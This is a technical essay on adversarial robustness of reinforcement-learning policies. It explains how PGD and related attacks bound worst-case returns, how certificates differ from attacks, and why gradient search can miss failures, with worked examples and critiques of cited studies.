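# Can a PGD attack certify the robustness of a learned control policy?

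## What an attack shows and what a certificate proves

Reinforcement learning trains software to act by trial and error. The software acts, a reward signal scores the outcome, and training adjusts the software to raise the score. The result is a policy, a function that maps an observation (camera pixels, joint angles, a GPS position) to an action or to probabilities over actions. The function is now usually a neural network. Small, carefully chosen changes to a neural network's input can change its output a great deal, so policies built from neural networks have this weakness too. For example, a car whose position reading is slightly off may plan a route into a wall.

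Anyone deploying a learned control policy would want to know how badly it can perform when its observations are slightly wrong. Attacking the policy means searching for perturbations of the observation that do harm, while certifying it means proving that a stated property holds for every perturbation within some limit. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes small gradient steps that raise a loss and pulls the observation back whenever it leaves the permitted range. Although PGD is easy to run and proofs are hard to obtain, PGD alone certifies nothing. The harm it finds is real, but a policy can score well under PGD and still be vulnerable to perturbations that the search missed.

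### An adversary that changes only the observation

The usual model of a control task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has states, actions, probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a, s′) for that step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The return is the discounted sum of an episode's rewards, in which the second reward is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.99, a policy that collects a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

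Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an adversary to this model and named the result the state-adversarial MDP. At each step the environment is in a true state s, but the adversary ν shows the policy some other state ν(s). The policy picks its action based on ν(s), and the environment then moves on from s. A wrong GPS reading, for example, changes where a car steers next but not where it is now. In older "robust MDPs", the adversary instead alters the physics, such as the mass or length of a limb, while the policy still observes the true state. Models of ordinary sensor noise give the errors fixed probabilities, whereas here the adversary picks the error that does the most harm. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, still presents the framework as a theoretical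 basis for studying attacks on observations.

Zhang and colleagues limit the adversary to a perturbation set B(s), the observations it may show in place of s, because an adversary that could show anything would make the problem trivial. In their experiments, B(s) contains every point whose coordinates each differ from those of the true state by at most a budget ε. On Atari games they set ε to 1/255 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, so each pixel can become at most one brightness level lighter or darker.

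Now hold the policy fixed and let the adversary vary over everything that B permits. Each adversary produces some expected return. The lowest of these is the worst-case return, written W(s) for an episode that starts in s:

W(s) = min over ν of the expected return from s when the policy observes ν(s) in place of s

Showing that one adversary attains this minimum takes an argument, because an adversary may show something harmless now to steer the system to a state where it can do more damage later. Zhang and colleagues treat the adversary as the decision-maker. Its actions are the observations it shows, its reward is the policy's reward with the sign flipped, and its environment is the original one with the frozen policy built in. Showing anything outside B(s) incurs a penalty so large that an optimal adversary never does it. This is an ordinary MDP, which under mild conditions has a deterministic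 optimal policy. So a worst adversary exists, and it can be as simple as one fixed observation for each true state.

### Refuting and certifying

A single adversary within B that lowers a policy's expected return to 79 refutes the claim that no adversary within B can push it below 80. If a thousand adversaries fail to do so, the claim is still unproved, because it covers every adversary within B. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey of adversarial machine learning, describes the same asymmetry for classifiers, where an attacker needs to demonstrate one way to succeed, while a defender must prove that none exists over a set of inputs too large to enumerate.

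For a fixed policy and a fixed perturbation set, three numbers always stand in this order:

> certified lower bound ≤ worst-case return ≤ return under any attack

The second inequality holds because the minimum is taken over a set of adversaries that includes any particular attack. A number is a certificate if it satisfies the first inequality. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021), a framework for certifying policies, defines a certificate on return as a lower bound on the perturbed return that holds for any perturbations within the budget, applied at every time step.

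PGD gives an upper bound on the policy's worst-case return. More steps, more random restarts or a better loss can bring that bound closer to the worst case, and they are worth the trouble, but the result is still an upper bound. A safety argument needs a lower bound on the worst-case return, which PGD does not provide.

The chain holds only when all three numbers refer to the same setting, and in published results they often do not. CROP allows the adversary the full budget ε at every step. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) defines a single budget for all the perturbations in an episode, so its bounds cannot be compared with the return under a PGD attack that can use the full ε on each observation. Sampling also makes the numbers at both ends of the chain slightly uncertain. A return under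 attack is an average over some number of episodes (Zhang and colleagues used 50), and a certificate based on random samples holds only with a stated confidence, which Li and colleagues set at 99%.

For most proof methods, a failed proof is as uninformative as a failed attack. *SoK* (2020), a review of certified robustness for neural networks, distinguishes complete from incomplete verification. In complete verification, the answer "not verified" guarantees that a harmful input exists, while in incomplete verification it may only mean that the bound was too loose. Most methods that scale to larger networks are incomplete. If a policy withstands PGD but fails certification by one of these methods, we still don't know whether it is robust.

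Wu and colleagues certified policies from nine training methods on two Atari games, a pole-balancing task and a simulated motorway, and also attacked them with 10-step PGD. The returns under PGD were consistently at or above the certified bounds, as they had to be if the proofs were sound. Over a wide range of budgets, the strongest of their bounds equalled the return under PGD. This establishes the worst-case return, since the attack gives an upper bound on it and the certificate gives a lower bound. In other cases, some methods with the same return under PGD had very different certificates. On the motorway task, two methods showed a clear gap between the PGD return and the bound under heavy smoothing. Wu and colleagues say the attack may have been weak or the bound loose, and the PGD return alone is not enough to tell which.

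PGD's misses are easier to count for image classifiers, because exact verification is feasible for some small networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports an exact solver that found a harmful perturbation within the budget for every test image on which PGD had found one, and for further images on which PGD had failed. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) compared accuracy under PGD with verified lower bounds for networks trained to be provably robust. Fixes to the attack changed the measured accuracy by between 0.58 and 1.61 percentage points, and could bring it within 0.46 points of the verified bound. These errors are small, but the networks were built to be easy to verify. The errors may not be as small for a control policy, because the adversary can attack at every step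 and one bad action changes the states that follow.

An attack on one policy and a certificate for another can together prove that the second has the better worst case. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that on Pong and a pole-balancing task, undefended policies under attack scored below the certified minimum for policies that act on deliberately noised observations. The attack gives an upper bound on the undefended policy's worst-case score, and the certificate gives a lower bound on the other policy's. Because the attack brought the first bound below the second, the policy with noised observations has the better worst case over all adversaries within the budget, up to sampling error.

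### A three-state example

Zhang and colleagues give an example small enough to work by hand. It has three states, S1, S2 and S3, and two actions. Action A1 stays in the current state, and action A2 moves from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3 and from S3 back to S1. The reward is 1 for taking A2 in S1 or A1 in S2 or S3, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may show the agent any of the three states at any time.

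Without an adversary, the best policy is to leave S1 and stay in any other state. It collects a reward of 1 at every step and has a return of 100 from any start. Under attack, the same policy performs as follows.

| What the adversary shows | Return from S1 | Return from S2 | Return from S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true state | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always S3 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always S1 | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
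| S2 when in S1; S1 when in S2 or S3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a tester starts every episode in S2 and uses an attack that always shows the policy S3. The policy's action for S3 is A1, which is also the right action in S2, so the policy stays in S2, earns 100, and looks perfectly robust. A second tester always shows it S1, which makes it move on at every step, and records a return of 33. Both returns are correct upper bounds on the worst-case return, but both are far above it.

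The last row shows the best the adversary can do. Starting in S2, the policy observes S1 and moves to S3, where it observes S1 again and moves to S1, earning no reward for either move. It then observes S2 and stays in S1 forever, still earning nothing. The first tester could have found this collapse with the original attack by starting in S1, where always showing S3 already gives 0. The result of an attack depends on where the episodes begin as well as on how thoroughly the attacker searches.

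Rewards in this example are never negative, so 0 is a certified lower bound on every policy's return. The bound is exact for the policy above but too low to be useful for others. A better bound is easy to prove for a policy that ignores its observation and flips a fair coin to choose between A1 and A2. Exactly one of the two actions earns a reward in each state, so the expected reward is 0.5 per step and the expected return is 50. The adversary can change only the observation, which doesn't affect the coin, so the worst-case expected return is also 50. This proof requires no search over attacks. Without an attack, the coin-flipping policy earns half the return of the best policy, but in the worst case it earns 50 and the best policy earns 0.

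The example also shows that robustness can require a trade-off between starting states. A policy that always stays put is also immune to the adversary, and it earns 100 from S2 and S3 but 0 from S1. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove that a state-adversarial MDP may have no policy that is best from every state.

### Exact evaluation, and where it stops

Non-negative rewards made the worst case easy to recognise here. The general method is a Bellman equation, that is, an equation that defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. For the worst case it reads:

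W(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ W(s′) ]

The right-hand side of the equation is the minimum, over every observation ŝ that the adversary may show, of the expected reward of the resulting action plus the discounted worst-case return from the next state. The policy π responds to ŝ, while the reward and the transition depend on the true state s. Zhang and colleagues prove that applying the right-hand side repeatedly, from any starting guess, converges to the worst-case return, because each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

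Their algorithm loops over every state s and, for each one, over every observation in B(s), which takes nine evaluations per sweep in the three-state example. It starts from a guess of 0 for every state. In S1, if the adversary shows S1, the policy takes A2 and gets 1; if it shows S2 or S3, the policy takes A1 and gets 0, so the minimum is 0. In S2 and S3, the adversary shows S1, which triggers A2 and again gives 0. No value has changed, so the computation ends after one sweep. It has found the worst adversary and, because it tried every observation, proved that no adversary does better, so the attack's value and the certified bound are both 0.

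This works for larger problems if someone can write out the list. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) computes a worst-case adversary for an agent on a grid with one target and several traps. The adversary can show the agent only a cell next to its true one. Without the adversary, the agent walks to the target and earns 1. With it, the agent hits a trap repeatedly, and its undiscounted reward falls without limit. The agent's policy was a lookup table with no neural network, so the fragility came from the policy itself.

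The inner loop cannot be completed when observations are continuous, because B(s) then has infinitely many points. Rounding the observations does not help much. An Atari frame has 210 × 160 pixels with three colour values each, or 100,800 numbers. If each number can stay the same or change by one level in either direction, a single frame has about 10^48,000 permitted variants. The outer loop over states fails for the same reason. The formula also requires transition probabilities, which nobody has written down for most simulators, let alone for robots.

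Practical methods therefore sacrifice either coverage or exactness. Attacks examine only some points of B(s), even when the attacker is itself trained by reinforcement learning to lower the return. Zhang and colleagues (2021) put the word "optimal" in quotation marks when a neural network acts as this adversary. Certificates cover all of B(s) but are inexact. Li and colleagues, for instance, face a non-convex, infinite-dimensional minimisation, so they replace the set of things the adversary can do with a larger set over which they can minimise. The minimum over the larger set cannot be higher, so the bound is safe but may be pessimistic.

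In 2020, Zhang and colleagues thought it impossible to certify a policy's return on most reinforcement-learning tasks, because the dynamics and rewards are too complex. A year later, Wu and colleagues obtained certified bounds on return for policies that average over random noise. Their tightest method follows every course of action that an adversary could force from a given starting state. It takes exponential time in the worst case, and each experiment took from a few hours to four or five days. By comparison, a 10-step PGD attack needs ten gradient computations per observation.

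## How PGD searches for a harmful observation

PGD works on one observation at a time. It keeps the network's weights fixed and varies the observation ŝ within B(s) to make a loss L(ŝ) as large as possible. The tester chooses the loss so that high values correspond to harmful responses, such as a changed action. Over B(s), the loss forms a surface with peaks, valleys and flat stretches. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient at any point, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each coordinate of the observation. PGD uses this gradient to approximate the surface near that point.

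### Climbing a tangent plane

The approximation is the surface's tangent plane. For a small change δ to an observation with d coordinates,

L(ŝ + δ) ≈ L(ŝ) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

where g₁ to g_d are the components of the gradient at ŝ. The attack now looks for the highest point of this plane within a small step. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each coordinate may change by at most α, whatever the others do, so the attack can maximise each term separately. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest at δᵢ = α if gᵢ is positive and at δᵢ = −α if gᵢ is negative. If gᵢ is zero, the attack leaves that coordinate alone. The best move on the plane is therefore

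δ = α · sign(g)

and it raises the plane by α(|g₁| + … + |g_d|). With a gradient of (3, −0.1) and α = 0.01, the attack adds 0.01 to the first coordinate and subtracts 0.01 from the second, for a predicted gain of 0.031. Moving the second coordinate gains only 0.001, but under an ℓ∞ limit it costs nothing. An ℓ2 limit caps the straight-line length of the whole change, so the coordinates share one allowance, and the best move then points along the gradient itself.

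Changes too small to see can matter because their effects add up. If each of the 100,800 numbers in an Atari frame has a derivative of size 0.01, changing each by 1/255 can raise the plane by about 4.

The true surface bends away from the plane, so the prediction gets worse with distance. PGD therefore takes a small step, computes a new gradient where it lands, and repeats. If a step leaves B(s), the attack projects the observation back to the nearest permitted point. For the usual perturbation set, this means clipping each coordinate to the range from sᵢ − ε to sᵢ + ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard attack on image classifiers. The full update is

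ŝₖ₊₁ = Π( ŝₖ + α · sign(∇L(ŝₖ)) )

where Π is the projection onto B(s). The name says "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the case of a single step of size ε from the true observation:

ŝ = s + ε · sign(∇L(s))

*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) traces FGSM to work on classifiers by Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014, and its use against policies to Huang and colleagues in 2017. FGSM uses the slope of the loss at the centre of B(s) to choose one point to test, usually a corner of the box. That point is the worst observation if the loss is linear across all of B(s), but may not be otherwise. Gross and colleagues ran FGSM after every action of a policy for Mountain Car, a task in which a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Most of the changes it caused in the policy's action came at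 the start of the episode or while the car was building up momentum.

### Step size, starting point and restarts

A common rule sets the step size to α = ε/K for an attack of K steps. Zhang and colleagues use it on Atari and start from the true observation. From that start, ten steps of ε/10 bring a coordinate to the edge of the box only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. A coordinate that moves up for nine steps and down for one finishes 0.8ε above its true value.

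Under this rule, more steps make the path finer but not longer. Zhang and colleagues raised the number of steps from 10 to 50 against their most robust Atari policies, and the rewards fell no further. If they shrank the step size to match, the 10-step and 50-step attacks could travel the same distance. In that case, the result is evidence that ten steps were fine enough to follow the slope from s, but it is little evidence about parts of the box that this slope doesn't lead to.

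To reach those parts, an attack can start from a random point in B(s). But under the ε/K rule the attack can move only ε in each coordinate, and the box is 2ε wide, so a run that starts near one face cannot reach the opposite one. A tester who adds random starts should therefore use a larger step size or take more steps of the same size.

Restarting PGD means repeating the search from new random points and keeping the observation with the highest loss. To test how much this adds, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs), until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. But the end points were about as far apart as random points in the box, so PGD had found many separate peaks of similar height. They conclude that much higher peaks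 are hard to find with gradients, but allow that isolated ones may exist.

### Choosing the loss

An attack on a classifier can use the image's correct label, but an observation in a control task has no label for the correct action. The usual substitute is the action a* that the policy takes on the true observation. For a deep Q-network (DQN), which scores every action by its estimated future return and takes the highest, Zhang and colleagues maximise the cross-entropy against a*:

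L(ŝ) = log( Σₐ exp Q(ŝ, a) ) − Q(ŝ, a*)

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that a softmax over the scores assigns to a*. It rises as the score of a* falls relative to the others. The attack is "untargeted", meaning that any action other than a* counts as a success.

A higher cross-entropy does not always bring the policy closer to changing its action. The margin loss, the highest score among the other actions minus the score of a*, is positive exactly when the action changes. One observation can have a higher cross-entropy but a lower margin loss than another, as in this example with three actions A, B and C, where the policy takes A on the true observation.

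| Observation | Scores of A, B, C | Cross-entropy | Margin | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 | 0.68 | −0.5 | A |
| Perturbed, first version | 1.6, 1.7, 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.1 | B |
| Perturbed, second version | 2.0, 1.9, 1.9 | 1.03 | −0.1 | A |

An attack that keeps the observation with the highest cross-entropy would keep the one that leaves the action at A and discard the one that changes it to B. Checking the action after every step avoids this mistake and takes almost no extra computation. Zhang and colleagues use a version of the margin loss when they train policies to resist PGD. Other attacks replace both losses with a critic's estimate of the future return, which has its own problems.

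Continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, need a different loss, because almost any perturbation changes the action slightly and only the size of the change matters. The maximal action difference attack of Zhang and colleagues maximises that size. With a single action μ(ŝ), the loss is proportional to

D(ŝ) = ( μ(ŝ) − μ(s) )²

and its derivative is 2( μ(ŝ) − μ(s) ) · μ′(ŝ). At ŝ = s the difference in the brackets is zero, so the derivative is zero however sensitive the policy may be. The same happens with many actions and many coordinates. The true observation is the lowest point of this loss, since no change can be smaller than none, and a smooth surface is flat at its lowest point. PGD that starts there computes sign(0) = 0 and never moves. FGSM returns the observation unchanged.

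A tiny displacement is enough to get the attack moving. If μ(x) = 3x and s = 0, then D(x) = 9x², with a slope of 0 at the centre and 0.018 at x = 0.001. The sign step ignores the size of the slope, so from 0.001 the attack moves at full speed. A random start provides such a displacement once. Langevin dynamics provides one at every step by adding random noise to the update:

ŝₖ₊₁ = Π( ŝₖ + η∇D(ŝₖ) + √(2η/β) · ξ )

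Here η is the step size, ξ is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise for each coordinate, and β is an inverse temperature, so a larger β means less noise. Zhang and colleagues print a minus sign before the gradient, but they describe the update as a maximisation, which needs the plus sign used here. They also give β as 10⁻⁵, which at a step size of 0.0075 would mean noise with a standard deviation of about 39, in a box that extends 0.075 either side of the true observation. It seems more likely that they meant 10⁻⁵ as the temperature, which would give a standard deviation of about 0.0004.

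In the attack, Zhang and colleagues add the noise to the gradient before taking the sign. The gradient is zero at the first step, so the noise alone decides the direction, and each coordinate moves up or down by η with equal probability. In later steps, the gradient can determine the direction. They also use Langevin updates during training, with 10 steps of ε/10 for PPO and 5 steps of ε/5 for DDPG, two standard algorithms for learning continuous actions. The method moves the attack away from the point where the gradient is zero, but Zhang and colleagues warn that it can still fall far short of the largest possible change.

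### A miss in one dimension

A policy with a single input is enough to show how PGD can converge and still be wrong. Let the true observation be 0 and the budget 1, so that the adversary may show anything in [−1, 1]. Suppose the margin loss is

L(x) = −1 + 0.5·ReLU(x) + 4·ReLU(−x − 0.6)

where ReLU(z), the most common nonlinear unit in neural networks, equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A positive loss means that the action changes. The loss has three straight pieces. From 0 to 1 it rises gently from −1 to −0.5. Between −0.6 and 0 it is flat at −1. To the left of −0.6 it climbs steeply and reaches its maximum of 0.6 at x = −1. The action changes for every x below −0.85.

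Suppose PGD takes ten steps of size 0.1. Software usually sets the slope of ReLU at 0 to 0, so an attack that starts at the true observation has a zero gradient and stays there. An attack that starts at 0.3 moves right until it reaches 1, where the projection would hold it even for ten thousand more steps. The loss rises from −0.85 to −0.5 and then levels off, as it would in a successful search for a peak. The tester finds a negative margin and concludes that no perturbation changes the action.

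The attack succeeds when it starts at −0.65. It moves to −0.75, −0.85 and −0.95, and the loss rises from −0.8 to −0.4, 0 and then 0.4. The next step would end at −1.05, so the projection returns it to −1, where the loss is 0.6.

Where a uniform random start lands decides the outcome:

- Half of the starts lie to the right of 0 and end at x = 1, with a loss of −0.5.
- Three in ten lie on the flat stretch and never move.
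- One in five lies to the left of −0.6 and finds the maximum.

Noise helps less here than a random start. Suppose the attack starts at 0 and adds noise before taking the sign, with the noise strong enough to determine the direction of a step on the flat stretch but too weak to reverse one on a slope. Each step on the flat stretch is then equally likely to go left or right. The attack has to reach −0.7 before it reaches 0.1, because the slope at 0.1 leads to the wrong end. With unlimited steps, it succeeds one time in eight. With ten steps, it has time to change the action only if the first seven all go left, which has a probability of 1 in 128.

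Restarts work much better. Each has a 20% chance of success, so the probability that ten all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With twenty-one restarts, it falls below 1%. One step per restart works as well here as a full run of PGD, because a step of size 1 from any start to the left of −0.6 ends at −1 after projection.

This remedy may not work in higher dimensions. Suppose an observation has d coordinates and the attack succeeds only if each one starts in a particular fifth of its range. If the coordinates are independent, one start succeeds with probability 0.2^d.

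| Coordinates | One start succeeds | Ten restarts all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 11% |
| 2 | 4% | 66% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 92% |
| 8 | 0.00026% | 99.997% |

Mądry and colleagues used 100,000 restarts. With eight coordinates, the probability that all of them would miss is still about 77%. Eight is small for a control task. Observations have eight coordinates in LunarLander, a standard task in which a policy lands a simulated spacecraft, and 376 for the simulated humanoid in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

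This calculation assumes that the coordinates are independent, which may be far too pessimistic for a real network. Harm may depend on only a few coordinates, or there may be many separate harmful regions, of which PGD needs to find only one. The gradient also couples the coordinates, so progress in one can create a slope in another. The many peaks of similar height found on image classifiers are consistent with this more optimistic view. A rare higher peak could still exist, however, because a search that never starts on its slopes would produce the same tight cluster of losses. PGD can also miss a harmful observation because of gradient masking, which makes the gradients unreliable for finding higher losses.

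### Settings in current use

PGD attacks on policies now usually take ten steps. In *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024) use 10-step untargeted PGD with an ℓ∞ limit and describe rewards under this attack as a widely used measure. Their budgets are 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255 on video games and go up to 0.2 on classic control tasks. For tests with larger budgets on two Atari games, they add 30-step PGD and versions of FGSM with random starts. One version tries several starts instead of taking more steps, and keeps the first result that changes the action.

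*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a software library for testing policies under attack, also defaults to 10 steps, with a step size of ε/10 and an optional random start. It limits the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm for policies with discrete actions and its ℓ2 norm for those with continuous actions, so the same ε allows different perturbations in the two cases.

Computing time is one reason to use few PGD steps and restarts. The attack runs once per image against a classifier, but at every time step against a policy. For an episode of 1,000 time steps, 10-step PGD needs 10,000 gradient computations. Ten restarts increase that to 100,000, and averaging over 50 episodes increases it to 5 million. This is practical for small policy networks but slow for networks that process images.

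More gradient steps do not guarantee more harm. Mohan and colleagues compared FGSM with PGD on LunarLander at five budgets from 0 to 0.05, with 120 episodes at each. Their score averages the return over the budgets and divides it by the return without an attack, so 1 means no drop in return. A DQN policy scored 0.793 under FGSM and 0.848 under PGD, so the single-step attack did more damage. Mohan and colleagues suggest that one gradient step was already enough to carry the observation across a sensitive boundary between actions, but that would not explain why PGD did less damage than FGSM. They give no error bars, so the difference may be noise. It may also be real, since both attacks raise a loss for the current time step, and a higher loss need not mean a lower return.

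The order was reversed for a policy trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions. It scored 0.967 under FGSM and 0.590 under PGD. Mohan and colleagues attribute this to the smooth gradients of such policies, which an attack with several steps can exploit. If the loss was the change in action and PGD used its random start, a zero gradient at the true observation would produce the same pattern. Mohan and colleagues specify neither setting for this comparison. Testing with FGSM alone would have shown a drop in score of about 3%, compared with 41% under PGD with the same budgets.

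## Why gradient search can miss failures that exist

PGD can stall for reasons unrelated to a network's robustness. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, where researchers have spent years breaking proposed defences. This evidence is relevant to control policies because the attack runs the same computation at each time step, changing a network's input to raise a loss.

### The best case for PGD

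Mądry and colleagues gave the strongest argument for treating a PGD result as more than one failed search. Because their random restarts all ended at similar losses, they conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only the loss and its gradient, would find a much higher loss than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD withstands all first-order attacks. They compared this to cryptography, which protects only against adversaries with limited computing time.

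Their MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, and their CIFAR10 network kept 46%. Accuracy was higher, at more than 95% and 64%, when the attacker had no access to the networks. This is expected if the gradients are informative, because an attacker who can use them should do better than one who can't.

The restart experiment bounds the share of starting points from which PGD would reach a higher peak, but not the height of that peak. If that share were 0.003% of the perturbation set, 100,000 random starts would all miss it about 5% of the time, so finding no higher peak in that many starts doesn't rule out a region of about that size.

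In high dimensions, a region can have a tiny volume and still be wide. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a box 98.7% as wide as the perturbation set in every coordinate fills 0.003% of the set's volume. With eight coordinates, a box that fills the same fraction is about 27% as wide as the set.

Mądry and colleagues correctly point out that no permitted attack can succeed if the maximum loss over the perturbation set is small enough. But PGD gives only a lower bound on that maximum. Their conjecture also leaves out attacks that don't follow the network's own gradients.

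### How gradients mislead the attack

Gradient masking occurs when harmful inputs exist but the gradients don't help find them. It has several causes, and each needs a different fix.

Gradient search can miss a failure because the loss may be too flat to provide a usable gradient. For a classifier with two classes, let m be the lead of the correct class over the other. The cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(−m)), and its slope with respect to m is −1/(1 + exp(m)). At a lead of 20, the slope's magnitude is about two billionths, and beyond a lead of about 104, single-precision arithmetic rounds it to zero. A sign step can still use a gradient of two billionths, but not a gradient of zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports this failure in classifiers trained on voting data. The classifiers often gave one class a confidence of exactly 1, and two of them returned zero gradients during the attack.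 A modified loss avoided the problem without any change to the networks.

The gradient's direction may also be unstable. Take the loss L(x) = x + 0.1·sin(100x) for x between 0 and 1, which rises by about 1 across the interval but has small ripples along the way. An attack that starts at 0 and takes steps of 0.001 stalls near the first crest, at x = 0.017, where the loss is about 0.12, far below the maximum of about 1.06. The gradient is exact at each point, but it reflects the ripples rather than the overall rise. Comparing the losses at any two points 0.5 apart would reveal the upward trend, which is one reason to try attacks that need no gradients.

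Randomness inside the network causes a similar problem. If a policy adds noise to its observation before acting, each gradient depends on one draw of the noise and may point the opposite way on the next draw. Averaging the gradient over many draws helps. Random networks can also make an attack look too successful, a risk noted in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023). If a policy picks a different action 1% of the time whatever it observes, a tester who tries 1,000 restarts and counts any changed action as a success will almost certainly record one. The tester should instead estimate how often each perturbation changes the action.

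Finally, part of the system may have no useful derivative. For example, if a controller rounds its sensor readings, the rounded value is constant between jumps, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, even if crossing one threshold changes the action. An attacker can get around this by computing the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged.

### Defences that passed PGD and later failed

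In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on some form of gradient masking. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partly by adapting their attacks to the cause of the masking, for example by averaging gradients for randomised defences and using smooth substitutes for non-differentiable ones. In the same year, Uesato and colleagues estimated the gradient from the network's outputs alone and brought the accuracy of several published defences close to zero.

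Adapting these attacks to each defence took skill. In 2020, Croce and Hein put together AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs little tuning. Two of them, APGD-CE and APGD-T, are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. A third, FAB-T, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps a change if it raises the loss. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 published models. For all but one, they measured a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

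Competent researchers often overestimated their own defences when they tested them with PGD. But many of the original evaluations used too few steps or a poor loss, and some of the defences kept a good part of their robustness, so these results don't show that PGD usually fails.

### Classifiers trained with policy gradients

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (June 2026), Zou, Zhao and colleagues trained image classifiers in two ways. Supervised networks learned from the correct labels by minimizing cross-entropy loss. The others treated classification as a one-step control task, in which the image is the state, the predicted label is the action, and a correct label earns a reward of 1. These networks learned by REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that makes rewarded actions more likely. To explore during training, they picked a label uniformly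 at random half the time.

The main results are for a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR10. PGD took 250 steps of length 0.3 with a large ℓ2 budget of 7.0, equivalent to changing every colour value in the image by about 32 out of 255. The attack reduced the supervised network's accuracy from 90.74% to 5.00%, but the RL-trained network's only from 88.50% to 55.77%.

Zou and colleagues then ran a transfer attack, which computes the perturbation on one network (the surrogate) and shows it to another. Here the surrogate was a supervised twin with the same architecture and training data, and the budget was the same. The RL-trained network kept 48.84% accuracy against perturbations made from its own gradients and 8.29% against those made on the twin. So for at least 40% of the test images, a harmful perturbation existed within the budget and PGD missed it, despite having full access to the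 network. This conclusion needs no theory of masking, because the transferred perturbations are themselves the missing failures. (The figure of 48.84% should match the 55.77% from the main experiment, which lists the same attack settings. Zou and colleagues don't explain the gap, but it is small beside the drop to 8.29%.)

Their gradient measurements suggest why PGD did badly. They measured the cosine similarity between the gradients at consecutive steps, which is 1 if the directions agree and −1 if they are opposite. It stayed around 0.8 for the supervised network but fell to about −0.2 for the RL-trained one, so each PGD step on that network tended to undo part of the previous one.

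As a rough calculation, suppose the similarity between two steps shrinks geometrically with the number of steps between them. If consecutive steps have a similarity of 0.8, 250 steps of length 0.3 would carry the attack about 14 units from the original image, so it would reach the limit of 7. If the similarity is −0.2, the same steps would carry it less than 4 units. The attack on the RL-trained network may therefore never have used much of its budget. This would also explain why perturbations made on that network barely hurt the others. The supervised twin kept 48.45% against them.

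Zou and colleagues also blame the size of the gradients, which was about 0.1 during the attack on the RL-trained network and 0.6 on the supervised one. This explanation seems less convincing because, by their own formula, the attack divides each gradient by its length, so a small gradient produces a step as long as a large one. They prove that smaller gradients lower an upper bound on how far the loss can rise along a PGD path, but this does not bound the highest loss in the perturbation set.

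#### Do the other attacks agree?

Zou and colleagues report that the RL-trained network's advantage almost disappears under AutoAttack, which they attribute to AutoAttack's stronger search. The budgets probably don't match, but if they did, this would be good evidence of masking. The budget for AutoAttack on CIFAR10 is also given as 7.0, without a norm. The table below compares AutoAttack's first component with two PGD attacks, one under an ℓ2 limit and one under an ℓ∞ limit. "Hardened" networks were also trained on perturbed images.

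| Six-layer network, CIFAR10 | PGD, ℓ2, 7.0 | PGD, ℓ∞, 8/255 | APGD-CE, norm not given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.00% | 13.35% | 15.42% |
| Supervised, hardened | 4.96% | 25.08% | 24.87% |
| RL-trained | 55.77% | 15.76% | 16.71% |
| RL-trained, hardened | 48.63% | 38.49% | 36.27% |

AutoAttack's figures are all within about 2.3 points of those for PGD under the ℓ∞ limit, so an ℓ∞ budget of 7/255 would fit well. An ℓ2 budget of 7.0 is hard to believe, because it would mean AutoAttack was much weaker than plain PGD against both supervised networks. Plain PGD already removes most of the advantage under the ℓ∞ limit, so the change of norm alone may explain the AutoAttack result, without a better search.

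The Square Attack figures have the same problem. The RL-trained network kept 11.96% accuracy and the supervised one 11.6%, which Zou and colleagues take as evidence that the advantage is specific to attacks that use gradients. But AutoAttack normally runs each attack only on images that the earlier ones failed to break, and the results are consistent with this because accuracy never rises from one attack to the next. If it was run that way here, 11.96% is the accuracy left after all four attacks, and Square Attack itself broke a further 1.8% of the images, which the three gradient-based attacks had missed.

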